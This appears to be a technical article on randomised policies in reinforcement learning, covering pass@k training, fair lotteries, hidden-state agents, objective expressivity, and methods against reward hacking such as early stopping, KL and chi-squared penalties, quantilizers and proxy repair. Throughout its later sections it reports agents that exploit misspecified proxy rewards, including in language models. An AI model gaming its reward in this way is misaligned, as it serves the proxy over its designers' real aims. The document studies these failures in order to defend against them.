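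Training for several attempts can lower single-attempt success. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the updates for pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction on any single problem but can conflict when averaged over many. For example, if a model uses X 90 per cent of the time and k = 8, the problems that need Y have a weight of about 3.8 and the others almost none, so training shifts the model towards Y. By the time it reaches an even mixture, single-attempt success has fallen from 0.54 to 0.50. This is worthwhile if something can pick out the correct answer among eight, but if users see only one response, single-attempt success is the true objective and the shift makes them worse off.

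### Fair allocation

Suppose a lender can make one loan, and two equally qualified applicants would each gain 1 from it. Choosing either applicant outright gives that person 1 and the other 0, while a coin toss gives each an expected gain of 0.5. The numbers are the same as in the worst-case example, with people in place of candidate rewards.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) measures fairness between groups in two ways. The egalitarian measure adds up the differences between the groups' expected gains, so lower is better. The Rawlsian measure is the expected gain of the worst-off group. If each applicant represents a group, the toss reduces the egalitarian measure from 1 to 0 and raises the Rawlsian measure from 0 to 0.5.

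A lender that cares only about expected profit has no need to randomise, because its best policy is a fixed cut-off that approves anyone whose chance of repaying is high enough. Gupta and colleagues used a German data set on credit applicants to examine what happens when the lender also cares about fairness. Under the egalitarian measure, randomised policies were fairer than deterministic cut-offs at the same level of profit, but eliminating the difference between groups entirely reduced the lender's utility to less than 75 per cent of its maximum. Under the Rawlsian measure, separate cut-offs for each group achieved fairness with about 98 per cent of maximum utility. How much a lender gains from randomising therefore depends on which fairness measure it adopts.

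Both measures apply to expected gains before the draw. Afterwards, one applicant has the loan and the other has nothing, just as if the lender had chosen without a draw. Someone who judges fairness only by final outcomes would see no benefit in the draw.

### Agents that cannot see the state

A randomised policy can also be uniquely best under an ordinary Markov reward if the agent can't see the state and has no memory. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan gave an example in 1994 with two states that look identical to the agent. In the first state, action A earns 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action B earns −1 and leaves it in the first. In the second state, A and B swap roles.

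Suppose the agent starts in either state with equal probability and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that always takes A, or always takes B, earns at most one positive reward before it gets stuck.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −9 |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B | 9 |

If the agent takes A with probability p at each step, its value is 9 × (4p(1 − p) − 1), which is highest at p = ½. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it splits the randomised policy into deterministic ones, and some of those, such as "A in the first state and B in the second", require the agent to tell the states apart.

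This matters when designers base a proxy only on what the agent can see. Such a proxy can give one reward to A and another to B, so its value is linear in p and some deterministic policy is always best. It can therefore never make the coin toss the only best policy, as the true reward does.

### What different kinds of objective can express

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of memoryless policies that each can produce. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they prove whether the first can produce every ranking that the second can. They compare whole rankings instead of best policies because training often fails to find the best policy.

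Markov rewards can't express a sudden jump in a policy's value, because the value changes smoothly with the action probabilities. In the earlier stay-or-leave task, an agent that leaves with any positive probability at each step is certain to leave eventually, while one that leaves with probability zero never does. A designer who cares only whether the agent eventually leaves therefore needs a ranking that jumps at zero. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent eventually leaves", can express this ranking. But each statement is either true or false of a run, so in a deterministic environment the logic can't put three deterministic policies in strict order, which a Markov reward can do easily.

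A more flexible approach is to assign any number to each complete run and rank policies by their average. Subramani and colleagues prove that even this can't express the goal of making a particular run happen with a probability of at least 0.5, with no further benefit above that. To rank a probability of 0.5 above 0.4, the designer must give that run a higher number than the alternative, but a probability of 1 then has a higher average than 0.5.

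To express such a goal, a designer has to average the reward first and then apply a function to the average. The most general version averages several rewards separately and combines the averages in any way. Cost limits, worst cases and both fairness measures have this form. This version can express any function of the visit counts, but it may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With ten states and four actions, that is 400 rewards.

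No kind of objective in the comparison was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with existing methods. Subramani and colleagues also point out that many methods for learning a reward from human feedback assume the reward is Markov. If people want a cost limit or a fair lottery, such a method can't represent that goal, however much feedback it receives.

### The defence of scalar reward

The reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Subramani and colleagues describe a continuing dispute in which Silver and colleagues argue that one such signal is enough to drive most intelligent behaviour, while Vamplew and colleagues argue that advanced AI needs several.

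Defenders can reply that many apparent exceptions come from describing the state too narrowly. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, and the agent earns 1 if its first two actions differ. A memoryless deterministic policy earns 0, while tossing a coin at each step earns 0.5 on average. If the state also records the first action, the reward becomes Markov and a deterministic policy can earn 1. A reward machine does this systematically by tracking a finite number of facts about the history, which determine the reward function that applies next.

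Memory also removes the need to randomise in most of the examples above, if the designers judge the agent by its long-run average.

| Objective | What allows a deterministic policy to do as well | When randomising still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost limit | Alternating risky and safe actions | A single decision |
| Worst case | Alternating the two actions | A single decision |
| Success within k attempts | Seeing which methods earlier attempts used | Independent attempts |
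| Fair allocation | Taking turns over many loans | A single loan |
| Hidden state | Remembering the last action | No memory |

To meet the cost limit with a deterministic policy, the state only needs to show whether the day is odd or even. A Markov reward that favours the risky action on odd days and the safe one on even days then makes that policy the unique best one. But the designers had to work out the solution before they could write this reward.

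When the model gets several attempts, a scalar reward can express the goal by giving 1 to any batch of k responses that includes a correct one. But the model writes each response without seeing the others, so it can't assign X to some attempts and Y to others. It has to choose between them at random in each attempt.

The need to randomise a single decision is harder to build into a reward function. The designers could add "toss a fair coin" to the list of actions and reward it so that a deterministic policy of always choosing the toss is optimal. But they would have to know the best odds in advance, and the reward would depend on how the agent made its choice as well as on what happened.

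Milosevic and Scherf instead recompute the reward as the policy changes. At each stage, the reward for an action is the rate at which the true objective would improve if the agent took that action more often. With X, Y and two attempts, this reward favours Y when the share of X is above 55 per cent and X when it is below. Small changes to the policy therefore lead to the best mixture, where the two rewards are equal. No fixed reward does this. In larger problems, however, the method may find only a local optimum. It also does not work with Q-learning, a common method that learns the value of each action, unless designers modify it.

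A more fundamental defence is that objectives which favour randomising for its own sake are unreasonable. If preferences between probability distributions over runs satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, they can be represented by assigning a number to each complete run. Subramani and colleagues cite three papers that add further conditions and derive a Markov reward, although its discount factor may vary between transitions. On this view, a designer who considers two options equally good but strictly prefers a coin toss between them to either one has made a mistake.

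That verdict is plausible for some worst-case objectives, since a designer with reasonable probabilities for the candidate rewards could average them instead. It is less convincing for the single loan, where many people would consider a lottery between equal applicants fairer than picking one. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such cases count against the conditions or the objectives.

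## What training on a proxy does to randomised policies

An agent usually starts training with a random policy, which lies inside the polytope of visit counts. Training on a Markov proxy moves the agent towards a corner of the polytope, where its policy is deterministic. It passes through many randomised policies on the way, and some of them may have a higher true value than the final one. Designers can stop training early or add a penalty that keeps the agent away from the corner, but either choice may reduce the reward they get.

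Suppose again that an agent makes a single choice among three actions with proxy rewards of 10, 9 and 0. In the earlier example the true rewards were 10, 1 and 0, so the proxy ranked the actions correctly. In a second case the true rewards are 6, 10 and 0, so the proxy is wrong about which action is best. In both cases the agent starts by taking each action a third of the time and always moves in the direction that raises its proxy value fastest. At first it shifts probability from the third action to the other two. Once the third action has no probability left, the agent moves along an edge of the triangle, shifting probability from the second action to the first.

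| Stage | Proxy value | True value (10, 1, 0) | True value (6, 10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: each action one third | 6.33 | 3.67 | 5.33 |
| Edge: first 53%, second 47% | 9.53 | 5.74 | 7.89 |
| Corner: always the first | 10 | 10 | 6 |

With true rewards of 6, 10 and 0 for the three actions, true value rises and then falls. It rises at first because the proxy correctly ranks the third action as the worst. On the edge, where the policy no longer takes the third action, true value falls because the proxy wrongly scores the first action slightly above the second.

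Karwowski and colleagues explain rises and falls in true value in any finite MDP using the angle between the proxy and true rewards, measured after removing the parts of each that affect all policies equally. If the angle is below 90 degrees, training from the interior always raises true value at first. At the boundary, the agent can follow only the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the boundary, and this part may point against the true reward. That can happen only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the boundary.

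In the example, the proxy is about 5 degrees from the perpendicular and 29 degrees from the true rewards 6, 10 and 0. A large angle doesn't guarantee that true value will fall. The true rewards 10, 1 and 0 are 50 degrees from the proxy, yet true value rises throughout because the first action has a higher true reward than the second. In larger problems, the path hits one boundary after another. After each turn, proxy value climbs more slowly and a fall in true value becomes more likely.

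### How often true value falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such falls are in small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They varied the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the agent pursues the proxy, in two ways:

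- Maximal causal entropy adds α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities to the reward at every step. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely.
- Boltzmann rationality is a softmax policy with temperature α. An action's score is the proxy value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards.

Under both methods the policy is almost random when α is large and almost deterministic when α is small. The first method allows for the agent's own randomness at later steps, while the second assumes perfect play at those steps. For a single choice, both give the same policy. If the true rewards are 6, 10 and 0, that policy's true value is 7.26 at α = 5. As α decreases, the value peaks at about 7.52 near α = 2.5, then falls to 7.08 at α = 1 and to 6 as α approaches zero.

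To compare environments, Karwowski and colleagues scaled each reward so that the worst policy is worth 0 and the best 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true value at any pressure minus the true value at full pressure. (Their printed definition reverses the subtraction, but they report drops as positive.) In the example, the drop height is about 0.15.

True value dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments' 30,400 data points. Small drops were much more common than large ones. Drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward (correlation 0.29) and slightly smaller when the agent discounted the future heavily. The number of states made no significant difference.

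The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. Later experiments don't estimate this either. Laidlaw and colleagues found that unrestricted training on the proxy took true reward below that of the base policy in all five of their environments, but they had picked several of these because earlier work had found reward hacking there. Karwowski and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models, and that it was less steep with larger reward models and more data.

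Each drop is a ranking reversal, because the proxy ranks the final policy above a more random one that is better under the true reward. Under a Markov true reward, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any policy reached during training, so these reversals don't show that randomness is valuable in itself. In the example, always taking the second action is worth 10.

A proxy that ranks every deterministic policy correctly and without ties cannot cause a drop at full pressure either, because the policy it ranks best is truly the best. The experiments therefore detect a coarser fault than misranking that appears only among randomised policies. A proxy can cause no such drop and still misrank many policies, as happens when the true rewards are 10, 1 and 0.

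### Stopping early

Suppose the designers know that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues advise them to stop training as soon as

proxy value gained ÷ distance moved in the polytope < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

where the length is that of the proxy as a vector, after removing the parts that affect all policies equally. Below this threshold, at least one reward within the angle θ would fall if the agent took the next step. If the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does on the path of fastest increase, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true value.

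In the three-action example, the gain per unit of distance along the edge is 9 per cent of what it was before. The designers should therefore stop on reaching the edge if θ is above about 5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 0.09. Stopping there gets them 7.89 instead of 6 if the true rewards are 6, 10 and 0, but 5.74 instead of 10 if the true rewards are 10, 1 and 0. The rule can't distinguish the two cases because the proxy is the same in both.

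Early stopping prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. Individual runs varied widely. Half the runs in environments with random transitions lost almost nothing. In the cliff grids, half lost more than 42 per cent. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The guarantee fails if the designers set θ too low.

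Karwowski and colleagues suggest a less wasteful use of the rule, in which designers pause training at the stopping point, gather more information about the true reward, and then resume with a better proxy. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy under the true reward if the designers can keep improving the proxy without limit.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Instead of stopping, designers can change the objective so that the agent settles on a randomised policy. The usual method in language-model training is to maximise

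J(π) − λ × E[Σ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ))]

Here J is the proxy value, π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). For a single choice, the best policy is

π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(R(a)/λ)

The trained policy gives some probability to every action that the reference policy uses, so a randomised reference policy leads to a randomised trained policy. If the reference policy takes all actions equally often, the penalty equals a constant minus the entropy, so maximal causal entropy is a special case.

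The penalty also protects against certain errors in the reward, for a reason that takes only one step to prove. For any probability distribution q over the actions, the sum of π(a) × ln(q(a)/π₀(a)) is at most the KL divergence, and equals it when q = π. Hence

J(π) − λ × KL = the minimum over q of Σ π(a) × [R(a) − λ ln(q(a)/π₀(a))]

The agent thus maximises its value under the worst reward of the form in square brackets. In terms of errors, if the proxy overrates each action by e(a), the penalised objective is a lower limit on true value whenever

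Σ π₀(a) × exp(e(a)/λ) ≤ 1

The same holds in a longer task if the condition is met in every state.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on whether the proxy's real errors meet the condition. The condition allows no action to be overrated by more than λ ln(1/π₀(a)), which is 4.6λ for an action that the reference policy takes 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the proxy wrongly rates such an action 10 points above all the others. At λ = 4 the agent takes it 11 per cent of the time, but at λ = 1 it takes it 99.6 per cent of the time. The condition also requires the errors in each state to average zero or less under the reference policy, so it excludes a proxy that overrates everything the agent can do in a dangerous state. If the proxy is accurate, the penalty only lowers the agent's true reward. With true rewards of 10, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and λ = 2.5, the agent earns 6.32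 instead of the 10 it would earn without a penalty.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much the agent can raise the probability of any action, however highly the proxy rates it. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designers start with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by proxy value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and draws one at random.

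*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula in which each action above the cut-off gets its base probability P(a) divided by q, and actions tied at the cut-off share what is left. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, the quantilizer's probabilities Q(a) satisfy

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a)

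With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. No other policy under the same limit on probabilities has a higher proxy value, because the quantilizer gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

Suppose there are 100 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution. The action with the highest proxy reward has a true value of −10, the next nine each have a true value of 9, and the ten after that each have a true value of 5.

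| Fraction kept | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 1% (the top action only) | −10 |
| 2% | −0.5 |
| 5% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 7.1 |
| 20% | 6.05 |

The proxy ranks the top action above a random choice among the top ten, although the random choice is better by 17.1. The cost bound is exact here because the harmful action's probability rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 per cent. Any of the nine good actions would be better still, with a value of 9, but the designers don't know which of the ten is the bad one.

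*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. If people often take a harmful action, limiting the policy to ten times their usual rate offers no protection.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent samples afresh from the top tenth (q = 0.1) of a distribution over actions at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. A plan that a person would carry out by chance once in ten billion attempts could become certain. Drawing a whole policy once from the top tenth of a distribution over policies is safer in this case, because it limits the factor to ten for the entire task.

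### Penalising changes in visit counts

Penalties on action probabilities have a similar weakness in long tasks. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, an agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of treatment. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but the patient's glucose gradually leaves the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true value.

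They therefore penalise changes in visit counts from those of the base policy, which Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes as the behaviour that the designers had in mind when they wrote the proxy, or that produced the data for it. With r again standing for the correlation between the two rewards under this policy, the lower limit on true gain given earlier leads to the objective

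J(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ′√(1 − r²)

where J is the proxy value per step and σ′ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence χ² to KL because it grows with the ratio of new to old visit counts, while KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm. It therefore penalises behaviour that the base policy rarely shows much more heavily.

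With the three actions and a uniform base policy, true rewards of 6, 10 and 0 have a 0.88 correlation with the proxy. The penalised agent takes the first action 56 per cent of the time and the second 44 per cent, which gives it a true value of 7.78. With true rewards of 10, 1 and 0, which correlate less closely with the proxy, the agent's true value is 5.81, compared with 10 for always taking the first action.

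In large environments, nobody can calculate visit counts directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and turn its output into a penalty. Their results, as median true reward over five training runs, were:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
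| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In language-model training, where each response counts as a single action, the two kinds of penalty are the same. True reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. All the penalised results use the weight λ that gave the highest true reward. Designers who can't measure true reward couldn't choose λ that way, although χ² on visit counts also did well over a wider range of weights.

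These methods provide protection by keeping the agent close to a trusted base policy, and the agent remains random only because that policy is random. If the base policy were deterministic, χ² would be infinite for any policy that took a different action in a state it visits, so the agent couldn't improve at all.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start instead from the worst case. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and ask which policy does best under the least favourable one. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy value over the base policy, in standard deviations. The worst possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is then

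r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² removes the part of the change in behaviour that directly serves the proxy, so the penalty applies only to the rest. The resulting limit can be much tighter. For the mixture of 56 and 44 per cent, the limit from Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a true value of 7.07, while this formula guarantees 7.78, the policy's actual value.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a similar objective for the worst reward within an angle θ of the proxy. In the three-action example with a uniform base policy, the optimal policy under both worst-case objectives is the mixture of 53 and 47 per cent where the training path first meets the edge.

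In experiments, Liu and colleagues obtained higher worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected of a method that maximises the worst case. They also report higher average reward over a wide range of correlations. Neither method offers a guarantee for actions that the base policy never takes, since the true reward for those actions could be arbitrarily bad.

### When no penalty weight works

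A penalty has to be weak enough to let the agent improve on the base policy and strong enough to deter it from exploiting the proxy. Suppose a safe base policy has a proxy value of 5, the policy the designers want has 10, and one that exploits the proxy has 50. Let their distances from the base policy be 0, 4 and 10, and let the penalty be λ times the distance. The desired policy beats the base policy only if λ is below 5/4, or 1.25. It beats the exploiting policy only if λ is above 40/6, or about 6.7, so no value of λ satisfies both conditions.

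Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this happens. In each of four gridworlds they trained ten sets of three agents: one in a version with no opportunity to hack, one on the proxy and one on the true reward. They randomised all the agents' policies, using either a softmax or 5 per cent exploration, and penalised the distance between their visit counts and those of the agent that had no opportunity to hack. The table gives the share of the ten sets in which the agent trained on the true reward ranks first under at least one penalty weight.

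| Randomisation and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploration, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Exploration, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

How the agents randomise matters a great deal, because it changes both their proxy values and their distances from the base policy. In Box Moving, a suitable weight never exists for softmax agents, but one exists in 60 per cent of the sets for exploring agents with the √χ² penalty. In Absent Supervisor, the softmax agents do better.

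These results don't contradict those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who asked only whether a penalised agent could improve on its base policy. An agent may do that with some intermediate policy even if no penalty weight ranks the best policy first. The test also ranks three fixed policies and involves no training with the penalty.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Before learning from a surprising reward, the agent predicts how it would behave if it trained on that experience and if it did not. It discards the experience if, by its current estimates, training on it would lead to worse behaviour. In their tests, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward, but it needs initial data that contains no reward hacking.

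### Repairing the proxy

Penalties leave the proxy's errors in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects them by repeatedly comparing two policies:

1. Train an agent on the current proxy.
2. Collect runs from this agent and from a reference policy.
3. Ask people which run they prefer in each pair.
4. Fit a correction to the proxy, preferably by lowering the reward of rejected runs instead of raising that of preferred ones, and start again.

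Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference policy if two conditions hold. People must compare, without error, every pair of runs that the two policies can produce, and they must judge each run by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because their simulated judges made mistakes. The repaired proxies still produced policies better than the reference policy in traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering environments. In the glucose environment, however, training for much longer on the repaired proxy eventually lowered true reward.

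If the proxy ranks the two policies correctly, it also correctly ranks every mixture that picks one of them at the start and follows it throughout. It may misrank an agent that mixes their actions at every step.

### How much randomness to keep

To choose how strong a penalty to use, designers have to estimate the true value of at least a few of the penalised policies. Weakening the penalty never lowers the proxy value of the best penalised policy, so designers who compare penalty strengths by proxy value will end up with no penalty.

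*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a middle setting to be best. It describes conditions under which random behaviour is harmless but a highly capable agent that fully optimises the proxy causes a catastrophe, unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. It also proves that, however little information the designers supply, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty give a better expected result than the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that proxy or the right penalty strength.

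*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly an agent optimises reduces performance across the board, and doesn't expect the benefits to justify that loss. The experiments on early stopping support this where the proxy is nearly right. They are less informative about cases like the glucose simulation, where the unpenalised agent did about eight times worse than the base policy and the penalised one came close to an agent trained on the true reward.

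Whether randomness helps also depends on what the designers know about the proxy's errors. Suppose they know that the true rewards are either 10, 1 and 0 or 6, 10 and 0. If they can put a probability on each possibility, randomising gains nothing, as with the uncertain rewards discussed earlier. Always taking the first action is best if the first possibility is more than about 31 per cent likely, and always taking the second is best if it is less likely than that.

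If the designers can't assign probabilities and want the best guarantee, the agent should take the first action 69 per cent of the time and the second 31 per cent. This gives an expected reward of 7.23 in either case, whereas always taking the first action guarantees only 6 and always taking the second only 1. But if the true rewards are 10, 1 and 0, the designers will have given up 2.77 for that guarantee.
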